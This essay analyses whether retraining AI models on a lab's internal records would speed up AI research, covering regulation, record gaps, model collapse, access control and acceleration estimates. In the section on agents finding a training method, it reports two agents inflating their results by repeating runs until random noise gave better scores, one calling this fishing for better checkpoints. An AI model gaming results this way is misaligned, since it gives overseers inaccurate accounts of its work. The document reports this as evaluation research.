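A customised model may be out of date before it is ready. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026, Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November. Neon replaced Argon in the Gemini app after seven weeks. By the estimate above, a Google team that began a full round on Argon the day it came out would have finished between 30 November and 4 January, when three newer models were already available.

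The other leading labs were also releasing new models quickly. On the day of its release, Artificial Analysis ranked Neon behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so OpenAI had already replaced GPT-6 Astra as its best model.

A model with a new name doesn't always have a new base, however. The labs could have produced some of these releases by repeating only the later stages of training, where Dubois says changes take days. A lab that had trained a base model on its records could keep that base while it repeated the later stages, but it would have to train on the records again if it replaced the base.

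Whether to switch to a new model depends on how much better it is. Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index and Carbon scored 60, a gap that a good customisation of Carbon might easily outweigh in daily work. But Neon needed about 21 minutes per task, while Carbon needed 36. A research team that runs agents all day might prefer Neon and give it the missing knowledge in documents.

A company can stay with an older base model for some time. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2 and still made it substantially better by using harder tasks and new training methods. But Cursor doesn't develop Kimi and had to wait for someone else's next model. A lab that produces a better base every few months gives up more by staying with an old one.

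The rewritten records and exercises are worth more to such a lab than any one set of customised weights, because the lab can use them to train each new model. Training on 10 billion tokens takes 25 minutes, so most of the effort goes into testing.

### A proposed waiting period

Regulation could add another delay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines possible US legislation that would, among other things, make a lab wait before using a new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it.

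A routine update would probably not fall under that wording, because a model that has learned about the data-loader fault and the names of some new tools is not significantly more capable in the usual sense. But retraining on a lab's records is meant to make agents better at AI research. If it works as its supporters hope, an update that doubled the speed of a lab's experiments might hardly change the model's score on a public benchmark, and a regulator who looked only at such scores would let it through.

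Small updates can also add up. If each of 52 weekly versions is slightly better than the one before, the lab ends the year with a much stronger model without ever having to wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each version with the last model that completed a waiting period.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. It has committed not to use a new model for capabilities research for 14 days after training, as quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The commitment covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" and doesn't require the advance to be significant, so read strictly it could include a weekly update that makes the best model slightly better. Häggström considers 14 days far too short to matter.

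If the wait did cover every update, a new version could still arrive every week, but each would be older when it arrived. The lab could do its testing during the wait. For the 12-week project, the average delay before a finding reached the researchers' agents would rise from 8 or 9 days to about 19 with a 14-day wait, 65 with a 60-day wait and 95 with a 90-day wait, which is longer than the project itself.

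A wait would delay a full round less, because testing, safety evaluation and staged release already take 24 to 31 days after post-training. If the lab first tried the model on staff who don't work on capabilities, a 14-day wait would add no time and a 60-day wait would add about a month. But a long wait for every update would remove most of the advantage of weekly retraining.

Forecasters have modelled how a waiting period would affect overall AI progress. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He assumes that the rule applies to every incremental improvement from January 2027, and calls this assumption generous. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day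 waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find that superintelligence would arrive about four months later. They say the effect is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

The same reasoning applies to a single lab. During the wait, its researchers would keep using the previous version and could put new findings into its context. A rule about new models would not obviously cover notes, so the second team's agent could still read the note about the data loader on the day somebody wrote it.

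Another of Amodei's principles might matter more for frequent retraining. As Lifland quotes it, companies would have to assess risks from alignment, monitoring and security each time they start training or internally deploying a new frontier model. If every weekly update counted as a new model, the lab would have to do 52 such assessments a year, so most would have to be short and automatic. Such checks are reasonable for a model that has learned a few new settings, but they would be poor at catching a gradual change in its behaviour.

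## What a lab's records leave out, and what it would have to withhold

A model can learn only from what people and agents wrote down, however often the lab retrains it, and researchers usually record their results more carefully than their reasons. Some of the records are wrong, and a growing share of all the records come from earlier models. Some also contain secrets that many of the lab's own staff aren't allowed to see.

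### What each kind of record contains

Code history is probably the tidiest record a lab has. It holds every accepted change with a date and a short description, so a model can learn how the codebase fits together and how engineers usually alter it. But it leaves out most abandoned ideas. If a researcher tries a new training method on a private copy of the code and deletes the copy after two days of poor results, the shared history has no record of the attempt.

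Code reviews are good material for teaching a lab's standards because they pair a criticism with the edit made in response. But a reviewer usually sees a change after the author has decided to make it, so the comments rarely cover whether an experiment was worth running. Colleagues who sit together may also settle an objection aloud and record only the approval.

Experiment logs contain settings, error curves and scores for thousands of runs. A model could learn from them which settings tend to go with which outcomes. But the logs often omit what question a run was meant to answer and whether anyone believed the result, so a score from a faulty test looks the same as any other.

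Researchers are most likely to record their doubts and reasons in chat, where they write before they have made up their minds. A model could learn from old arguments how researchers choose between two explanations. But a message such as "same thing as last week, reverting" means little without the earlier conversation, and many arguments end with a suggestion to talk in person.

Design documents describe a plan and often the alternatives the team rejected. Teams seldom update them when the plan changes, so a model trained on them may learn the planned system as if it were the one the team built.

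Agent transcripts are the most detailed of a lab's records. They include each command, its output, and usually some of the agent's reasoning, which makes them useful for teaching a model how to investigate a fault. But a transcript ends when the session does, so it won't show whether a repair failed a month later.

Published research has similar gaps. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) measured them by checking 23 machine-learning papers against a list of 8,921 details that experts considered necessary for reproducing the work. The papers fully specified only 45 per cent of these details, and missing settings made up about a quarter of the gaps. A lab's internal files should cover settings much more fully, because they include the configuration files, but they may cover abandoned work little better than papers do. Liu and colleagues consider the path of exploration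 absent from papers and code repositories, and only partly present in experiment-tracking software.

### A project with forty runs

Suppose a team wants a better filter for web text, one that scores every page and drops those below a threshold. The team trains 40 small models on differently filtered text, and after eight weeks it adds the filter to the lab's shared code with the settings from run 31. A newcomer who then has to improve the filter gets the final code and the log of all 40 runs.

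| The newcomer's question | Answer in the code or log | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| What threshold does the filter use? | 0.62 | The same |
| Which run scored best? | Run 23 | The same |
| How much do scores vary by chance? | Runs 5 and 6 had identical settings and scored 0.4 points apart | Roughly that, though two runs are few |
| Why did the team choose run 31 over run 23? | None | Test questions had slipped into run 23's training text, as a researcher mentioned in a meeting |
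| Why did runs 17 to 19 end early? | "Cancelled" | Another team needed the chips |
| Why did nobody try a threshold above 0.8? | None | A colleague had tried it on an earlier project, with bad results, and never wrote it up |
| Would the filter help a much larger model? | None | Nobody has tested it |

A model trained on this code and log might well recommend going back to run 23. If the lab had a model rewrite the log for training, that model might also add that runs 17 to 19 ended early because they were going badly, and the next model would learn that three good settings had failed.

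A researcher could have filled most of these gaps with a sentence, such as "ignore run 23, test data leaked" beside the result. Since models learn weakly from a single mention, the lab would also have to repeat the warning wherever run 23 appears in the training text. The newcomer could not learn from any notes whether the filter helps a larger model, because that takes another experiment.

### Recording more of the process

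Labs can record more than they used to because agents write down their steps as they work. Liu and colleagues point out that when a researcher works with a coding agent throughout a project, most of the instructions, intermediate results and abandoned directions already exist as text. Their software reads each session after it ends and files the important events. For a dead end, it saves the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson. It also labels each entry as coming from the researcher or the AI, and treats the AI's suggestions as provisional until the researcher confirms them.

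This could preserve a lot of what a lab pays to learn. In 24,008 agent runs on a set of AI research tasks, failed runs accounted for 90 per cent of the cost. Liu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 questions about failed attempts at those tasks. It answered 81 per cent correctly from structured records of the attempts, and 16 per cent from a polished write-up and the code. The comparison used only 35 questions, and a large gap was almost certain because the write-up left out the failures. But it does show that an agent can find and use such knowledge once somebody has recorded it.

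Agents then had eight hours to improve on existing solutions to five of the tasks. Those with records of earlier failures made a useful first move sooner on all five. On one task, an agent with the records settled on a good approach after nine minutes, while the agent with the write-up took over six and a half hours to notice the same idea. On another, the agent without the records tried a method, gave it up, and tried it again five and a half hours later, apparently because it had forgotten the first attempt.

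By the end, the agents with the records were ahead on only three of the five tasks. On the other two, they worked through the recorded ideas while the agents without the records found better solutions, in one case by compressing the input to 8-bit numbers, an idea that wasn't in the records. An older model, Sonnet 4.5, did better with the records on both of those tasks. So the experience of weaker agents may hold back a stronger one. This is a problem for a retraining loop, where the records always come from earlier models. Liu and colleagues suggest marking each entry with the kind of model that produced it, so that later models can discount entries from weaker ones.

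All these agents read the records in their context. Training a model on the records might produce the same early lead and the same narrowness, but the experiment doesn't test that.

The software also misses anything that happens without an agent present, such as the meeting about run 23. A lab could transcribe its meetings, though people may speak less freely if they know a model will learn from what they say. Patel thought that text summaries of experience would lose more in other fields than in software engineering, because less of the work in them is text. Research probably falls between software engineering and those fields.

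Recording more also gives people more to check. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that human experts may find detailed agent logs illegible, which would make oversight harder. A lab that trained on millions of pages of such logs would have to rely largely on other models to find the mistakes in them.

### Results that somebody later overturned

Training on a complete archive can still teach a model the wrong thing, because a result and its correction may be in different files. Public research has the same problem with retracted papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open models about 161 prominent retracted articles. Each model wrongly classed over 80 per cent of them as not retracted. There were only 55 false claims of retraction for 34,070 sound articles. The models seem to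 treat published results as valid by default, and a model trained on a lab's archive might well treat run 23 the same way.

Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, studied official corrections to European Union laws. In one legal dataset, 95.5 per cent of the errors that Gracia could check remained uncorrected. Five models then answered 59 questions about serious errors without any documents. More than half the time, they gave neither the corrected nor the uncorrected version. When they gave one of the two, it was the uncorrected version in 45 per cent of cases.

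Gracia next showed the models both versions side by side. They picked the corrected text 53 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. When each version carried its date and a label identified the correction, they picked the corrected text 93 per cent of the time, and the four larger models almost always did. Another AI model did nearly all the study's reading and judging, and Gracia co-founded a company that sells related tools, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The labels were in the prompt, and Gracia didn't test whether labels in training data would work as well.

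The finding still suggests that a lab can't expect a model to tell from the text alone which of two contradictory records is right. It would be safer to put a mistaken result and its correction in the same training example. Deleting the mistaken result would remove the error, but also the warning to anyone who might repeat it.

Somebody has to find the contradictions first, and AI could do some of this work. Liu and colleagues took 23 research records and added to each a claim recommending an approach that the same record listed as a dead end. An AI auditor caught all 23. A lab's archive would be a harder test, because the correction to a run might be one message in a chat channel where nobody mentions the run by number.

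### Records written by AI

AI writes or drafts most of the code at companies such as Google, so a lab that left out agent-made data, as Kini and colleagues did, would soon leave out most of its own work. If it included that data, each model would learn partly from what earlier models wrote.

The best-known warning about training models on model output is a 2024 study by Shumailov and colleagues, who trained a series of models on text generated by earlier models in the series. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they found that rare events in the original data disappeared and the models' output narrowed, an effect researchers call model collapse. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes an early stage, in which errors accumulate, and a late stage, in which the rare events are permanently lost.

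A small calculation shows how a rare fact disappears. Suppose one record in 1,000 mentions a certain fault, and a model writes 1,000 new records that mention it at the same rate. The chance that none of them mentions it is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the next model trains only on the new records, the fault has a 37 per cent chance of dropping out after one round. The model can't recover the fault unless it reappears from an outside source. This would hurt a lab badly, because many of its most useful local facts are rare.

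*Chasing Shadows* (2025) repeated this kind of training with code for ten generations, with the same result. Both experiments are harsher than anything a sensible lab would do, because each generation learned from its predecessor's output, while a lab would still have its old human records. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites several studies in which accumulating real data across rounds, instead of replacing it, reduced the damage.

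Researchers disagree about how much human data is enough. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) found that 10 per cent real data in each round prevented collapse in a model with 125 million parameters. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes from a theoretical analysis that more is needed than earlier work implied, and that small fixed shares may fail. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving with scale. These results partly concern different kinds of failure, since a model can stop improving without collapsing.

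OpenAI reports 3.1 days of agent work for each human day, which means people do about a quarter of the work. But agents write much faster than people, so people could easily be writing less than 10 per cent of the text.

That share may be too pessimistic a measure, because agents' records contain more than the models' own words. When an agent runs a program, the error message comes from the compiler and the score comes from the experiment, just as they would if a person had typed the command. A lab can also check much of the code before training on it. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* argues for keeping code that compiles or runs correctly, rather than relying on a model's approval of its own code, which doesn't depend on whether the code works.

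Human edits can serve as another filter. Google's Smart Paste feature, which adapts copied code to its new location, tracks what happens to the code it generates, and about 58 per cent of the characters are still there half an hour later. Edits like these show a lab which AI-written code people left alone and what they changed. But *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) notes that retraining a model on outputs chosen by people or a reward model in effect trains it for their preferences. A lab that kept only the reports its researchers liked could end up training its model to write reports that researchers like.

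Explanations are much harder to filter than code. Suppose an agent wrongly blames a failed experiment on its learning rate. The report passes every automatic test, the next model learns the explanation, and its agents repeat it in their own reports. After two rounds of retraining, a researcher who searches the archive finds a dozen documents that agree. A lab could limit this by recording which model wrote each explanation and whether anybody had tested it, and by labeling the untested ones as guesses in the training data.

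### Knowledge that only some staff may have

Labs restrict some information even internally, such as the design of an unreleased model or a partner's confidential data. Model weights have no equivalent of a file system's check on who is opening a document. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues write in *Permissioned LLMs* (2025) that access controls "can completely break down" when a model trained on restricted data serves people with different permissions.

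In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can reveal a secret by repeating it word for word, by paraphrasing it, or by accident while drafting an email. In a lab, someone might ask for a sensible filter threshold and get the setting from a project they aren't supposed to know about. An engineer can't easily isolate the sensitive part of the model either, because knowledge is spread across the network and entangled with general abilities, according to *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026).

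Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft propose a strict rule that lets people use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document used to fine-tune it. The lab then has to choose between training on more documents and letting more people use the model. For example, it might be able to train a model on 60,000 documents for all 1,000 of its staff, or on 90,000 documents for the 50 people who may read them all.

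Finding the best combination of documents and users is a hard mathematical problem. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, which lets companies fine-tune models on their own data, uses a shortcut based on existing permission lists. For each list, it finds all the documents that everyone on the list may read, then adds anyone else who may read the same documents. This is safe, but a model for the whole lab would learn nothing from restricted projects, which may well include the lab's best research.

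### Differential privacy on JetBrains' code

A lab could also train on everything but limit how much the model retains from any one record. In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) tried this at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. They used LoRA to fine-tune Mellum, a code-completion model with four billion parameters, on the company's internal Kotlin code.

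Differential privacy changes the training step. The program works out the gradient for each example separately and shrinks any that exceed a set size. It then averages them and adds random noise before it adjusts the weights. The aim is to make the resulting model nearly the same whether or not any one example was in the data. For two datasets D and D′ that differ by one example, and any set S of possible results of the training M,

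P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε (the privacy budget) gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

Grigorenko and colleagues tested the result with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell from a model's responses whether a text was in its training data. Their attack score is the chance that the attacker ranks a training snippet above an unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

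| Model | Internal examples | Attack score | Text overlap | AI judge | Longest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | None | Not given | 69.3 | 0.676 | 0.532 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8 million | 0.901 | 75.3 | 0.753 | 0.643 |
| With differential privacy | 80,000 | 0.606 | 74.8 | 0.730 | 0.613 |

The last three columns measure completion quality. With a hundredth of the data, the private model kept about nine-tenths of the improvement in text overlap and about seven-tenths on the other two measures, which is a good result for code completion. However, Grigorenko and colleagues don't report results for an ordinary model trained on the same 80,000 examples, so some of the drop in the attack score may have come from the different amount of training. They used the model only for research.

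The formal guarantee is also weak. The final ε was about 30, and a bound of e³⁰, roughly ten trillion, rules out almost nothing. The paper argues that privacy budgets this large still work well in practice, but that claim depends on the attacks researchers have tried.

The main difficulty for a lab is that differential privacy works against much of the purpose of retraining. If only one record contains the settings of run 412, a strong guarantee would make the model come out about the same with or without that record. The model would still learn naming conventions that appear in thousands of files. The lab could rewrite the record in hundreds of versions to make the model learn the settings, but a guarantee that covers each version separately would no longer protect them. Bhatt and colleagues similarly object that when sensitive information is spread over related records, protecting the whole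 group would take so much noise that the model would no longer be useful.

### Separate models and add-ons for each team

The simplest reliable solution is to train a separate model for each access level, which *DOMBA* (2024) calls a basic approach. A lab with five levels would have to train and test five models in every round, and some would have too few users to run efficiently. Bhatt and colleagues consider a model for every user far too expensive.

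Small LoRA add-ons to a shared model take less compute to train than separate full models. In *AdapterSwap*, Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained one add-on for each group of documents with the same access permissions. For each question, a program picks the most relevant add-on that the user is allowed to use. They tested this by giving models the first half of a document and measuring their perplexity on the rest (e raised to the log-perplexity, so lower is better). The open model Mistral had a perplexity of 1.9 with the right add-on and 28.2 with that add-on blocked, so the restriction worked. If the lab has to withdraw a document, it retrains only one add-on.

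Combining add-ons worked badly. Mistral's perplexity rose to 34.8 with the two most relevant add-ons and 43.0 with three, which is worse than having no access to the right one. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) reports a similar problem with merging add-ons trained on five separate documents, and changing the merging method didn't help. *Pause Recycling LoRAs and Prioritize Mechanisms to Uncover Limits and Effectiveness* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that adding such weights together doesn't let a model chain facts from different add-ons. An agent with two teams' add-ons might therefore fail to connect run 412 with the new project that copied its settings.

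*FlexOlmo* (2025) offers a more promising design, a mixture-of-experts model in which different organisations train their own experts on closed data and users can switch each expert on or off without further training. Adding these experts to one trained on public data improved results by 41 per cent on average. The tests used seven specialised datasets, whereas a large lab might have dozens of restricted projects whose members change every month.

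Until such designs work at that scale, a lab would probably train its shared model only on what all its researchers are allowed to read, and keep the rest in documents with ordinary access permissions. Agents on the most secret projects would then have to read up on their own team's work at the start of every session.

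## Whether missing lab knowledge is what limits AI researchers

Even a perfect retraining loop could save only the work that agents and researchers now waste because they don't know what the lab knows. If a share s of all the work goes into rediscovering things that somebody there has already found out, removing that waste multiplies the lab's output by

1 / (1 − s)

If retraining eliminated the time lost to missing lab knowledge, a team that had been losing a sixth of its time would get 20 per cent more done, and one that had been losing 2 per cent would get about 2 per cent more done. No lab is known to have published a measurement of the share of time lost. The available evidence is indirect, and comes from tests of agents doing research alone and from estimates of how much AI already speeds up the labs.

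### Agents that had to find a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can make a discovery in machine learning comparable to one that people have made. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The agent has to develop a new post-training method that beats a strong existing baseline. It does the whole project itself: it comes up with ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments and analyzes the results. Epoch AI then compares the agent's improvement with that of a recent paper the model has never seen, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. That paper's method, SDPO, trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes.

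Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Only Sol improved on the baseline, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. On a generous count, it achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. But Sol's method made training much slower, and at equal running times the part of the method that followed the rules achieved only 15 per cent. If SDPO had raised a score from 50 to 60, that part would have raised it to 51.5.

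Both models also reported inflated results. When they made no progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A lab's records wouldn't have helped here, because the transcripts show that both models already knew the improvement was noise.

Epoch AI then ran the test on GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose more recent training data probably included the SDPO paper. Both showed signs of having memorised its details. This test is more informative about retraining, because a retraining loop aims for roughly the same situation, with an important finding already in the model's weights. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly reimplementing SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried SDPO but stopped after several negative experiments. Neither matched the original result, nor did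 Fable 5 when it had the paper's full text in its context.

So the knowledge helped Astra, perhaps a great deal, but it wasn't enough, whether it was in the weights or in the context. But papers leave out many settings that a lab's own files would contain. Fable 5.1 might have abandoned SDPO because of one bad setting, and the inventors' experiment logs might have shown which one, though Epoch AI didn't test that.

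*Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a similar study, in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. The agents had six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and a virtual machine. The researchers who wrote the papers scored the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

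The table lists what went wrong in the two studies. The last column is inference, since neither study gave the agents a lab's records.

| Failure | Study | Would a lab's records have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Found no idea as good as the paper's | InnovationEval | A little, by showing what others had tried |
| Gave up on a method that works | InnovationEval | Probably, if the logs contained the right settings |
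| Repeated runs to exploit random variation | InnovationEval | No |
| Misjudged what was good enough to publish | Kirgis and colleagues | Somewhat, through past drafts and reviews |
| Failed to turn back from a poor direction | Kirgis and colleagues | A little |
| Managed time and computing power badly | Kirgis and colleagues | Somewhat, since logs show how long jobs take |
| Drifted away from the instructions | Kirgis and colleagues | No |
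| Responded unimaginatively to flaws in the research design | Kirgis and colleagues | A little |

Most of these are failures of judgement. Patel would reply that people get their judgement from experience, and a researcher who has watched fifty projects fail learns when to stop. Training on the records of fifty projects might teach a model some of that judgement, but those records often leave out why a project was stopped.

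Models' judgement also gets better as the models improve in general. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* compares how fast models can make a small image classifier train. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the schedule, from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable 5 found new ways to improve a record-holding recipe, though it had no internet access and no more local knowledge than the older models.

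### Anthropic's faster progress

If agents badly needed a lab's private knowledge, they shouldn't be able to speed up a lab much without it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that they have already done so at Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

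The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR had better evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

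Doubling progress would require researchers to get far more than twice as much done, because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, but this is weak evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably.

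Kwa (2026), also of METR, gets a lower estimate than Cotra from the amount of code Anthropic merges. The company's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else got faster, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The factor could be around 2 if the newer code is wordier. Kwa's estimate covers an earlier period than Cotra's and leaves out AI's help with work other than coding, which explains some of the difference.

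Even a factor of two is many times larger than the 20 per cent that the team in the opening example would gain. But most of the speed-up seems to be in engineering. Kwa quotes Anthropic's statement from April 2026 that the acceleration was concentrated "in engineering execution rather than research judgment". In the autumn, according to Bot Mutiny, METR still found that AI couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own. An agent can read a codebase before changing it, so Anthropic's experience shows mainly that missing knowledge isn't a serious obstacle to engineering. It's weaker evidence about choosing experiments, where more of the knowledge is in people's heads.

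The published remarks by Anthropic's staff don't settle this either. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article, quotes one researcher who describes being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". None of the staff quoted mentions agents knowing too little about the lab. But a researcher who spends ten minutes every morning briefing an agent may see that as part of the job and not mention it as a bottleneck.

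Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. A severe shortage of lab knowledge would presumably have been such a bottleneck, but outsiders can't check whether METR considered it because Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks.

AI's help may also explain less of the acceleration than METR thinks. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, when agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 looks similar and could be the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. In that case, Anthropic's figures would be weak evidence about what agents can do without lab knowledge.

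### The compute objection

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI made the researchers faster but thinks METR gives it too much credit. The argument uses Greenblatt's model of research, from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here means the combined work of people and AI, and research compute is the computing power a lab uses for experiments. Doubling both doubles progress, but doubling only labour raises it by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, because the extra ideas can't be tested until compute is available.

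If AI doubles what researchers can do, a sensible lab will want to double its research compute too. Labour then contributes a factor of 1.46 and compute a factor of 1.37, which multiply to 2. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 per cent of that gain and compute for 45 per cent. Splitting METR's 80 per cent in the same proportions attributes 44 per cent to AI and 36 per cent to research compute, with the remaining 20 per cent due to other causes. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, but according to Barlark's summary it didn't rule out growth in the compute used for experiments.

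Tadepalli assumes that the lab can get more compute at a constant cost. In practice the lab has to buy chips or take them from training and from paying customers, and each additional chip may cost more than the last. Barlark reports that AI would get the full 80 per cent of the credit only if that cost rose about two and a half times with each doubling of compute, which seems steep. The dispute may also be partly about accounting, since METR could reasonably credit AI with the effect of chips that the lab put into research only because AI had made them more useful.

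The objection matters for retraining because, if chips are scarce, training on old records takes cluster time away from experiments.

### What retraining would have to gain

Greenblatt's model gives a rough idea of whether this would be worth it. Suppose retraining raises a lab's effective labour by 20 per cent and uses 5 per cent of its research compute. Progress changes by a factor of

1.20^0.55 × 0.95^0.45 ≈ 1.105 × 0.977 ≈ 1.08

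so it rises by about 8 per cent. To break even, the labour gain has to make up for the lost compute:

labour gain = 0.95^(−0.45/0.55) − 1 ≈ 4.3%

By the formula at the start of this section, that means saving about 4 per cent of all work, or 20 minutes in an eight-hour day. The 20 per cent gain means saving 80 minutes.

The 5 per cent assumption fits the earlier estimates. On the illustrative cluster of 10,000 chips, one quarterly round on a trillion tokens takes 42 hours. Thirteen weekly updates, each starting from the quarterly version and using an equal amount of replay, take another 76 hours. Together they use 5.4 per cent of the cluster's time over the quarter, not counting post-training and tests.

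Greenblatt isn't sure of the exponents and considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible either way round. The choice matters a lot:

| Exponents for labour and compute | Progress with 20% more labour and 5% less compute | Labour gain needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | +11.9% | 2.2% |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | +8.0% | 4.3% |
| 0.30 and 0.70 | +1.9% | 12.7% |

These figures cover only progress in algorithms and methods. Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which wouldn't speed up. An 8 per cent gain in research would then make overall AI progress about 5 per cent faster.

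Greenblatt acknowledges that the model leaves out diminishing returns. Ideas get harder to find as a lab uses up the easy ones, so a lasting 20 per cent increase in labour wouldn't keep progress 8 per cent faster for ever. The model also treats all labour as interchangeable. If retraining saves time only on faults like the one in the data loader, while the lab is waiting for somebody to choose the next experiment, the saved time speeds up progress much less.

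The estimate also leaves out several effects specific to retraining. Knowledge can save compute as well as labour, because a model that remembers a failed experiment needn't repeat it. If this freed as much compute as the training uses, 5 per cent, the gain would be 10.5 per cent. Retraining can also make a model forget some of its abilities. If that made it 5 per cent less productive at everything, the gain would fall from 8 per cent to about 5.

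The calculation depends most on how much notes help. Many labs already give agents documents, so the benefit of retraining should include only what it adds to them. Suppose good notes alone raise labour by 15 per cent, and notes and retraining together raise it by 20 per cent. Retraining then adds 4.3 per cent (1.20 / 1.15 = 1.043), which only just covers the cost of the compute.

### What people still supply

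Google DeepMind's account was very different from Anthropic's. The lab had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That account may be out of date. By late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

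Google also has the best-documented model trained on a company's own records. If people had to steer AI mainly because it didn't know the company, that model should have removed much of the need for steering. But Google hasn't published how often its AI researchers use the customised model, or how much steering they would need to do without it.

Missing lab knowledge may be only a small barrier. Anthropic seems to have sped up a great deal without any known retraining loop. Tom's Hardware reports that by May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. An agent that doesn't know the lab ought to find such tasks particularly hard, because they leave a lot unsaid. But Anthropic could be training on its own records without saying so, which would weaken this argument. OpenAI's figures on how well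 its models predict its code leave open the possibility that it is doing the same.

The other reading is that people still provide the lab knowledge. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who direct and review code they no longer type. An engineer who tells an agent which launch script to use, or warns it about a misleading result, is supplying knowledge that a retrained model is supposed to have already. Progress could then be fast but still much slower than it would be if the same agents knew as much as the engineer.

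We can't tell these apart from the 88 per cent figure, because people steer agents for several reasons. Suppose an agent working on the web-text filter proposes going back to run 23. One researcher objects that test questions had leaked into that run's training data, which is a fact a model could learn. Another thinks the filter isn't worth another month, which is a judgement. A third researcher reads the code and approves it with a small change because the lab requires a person to take responsibility. If a third of all steering only supplied missing facts, and retraining supplied all of them, the share of changes that need a human would fall from 88 to about 59 per cent.

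The evidence suggests that missing knowledge is a fairly small obstacle in engineering, where agents can read the code. This is less clear in research, but the agents that knew about SDPO still couldn't match it, which suggests that judgement and execution matter more.

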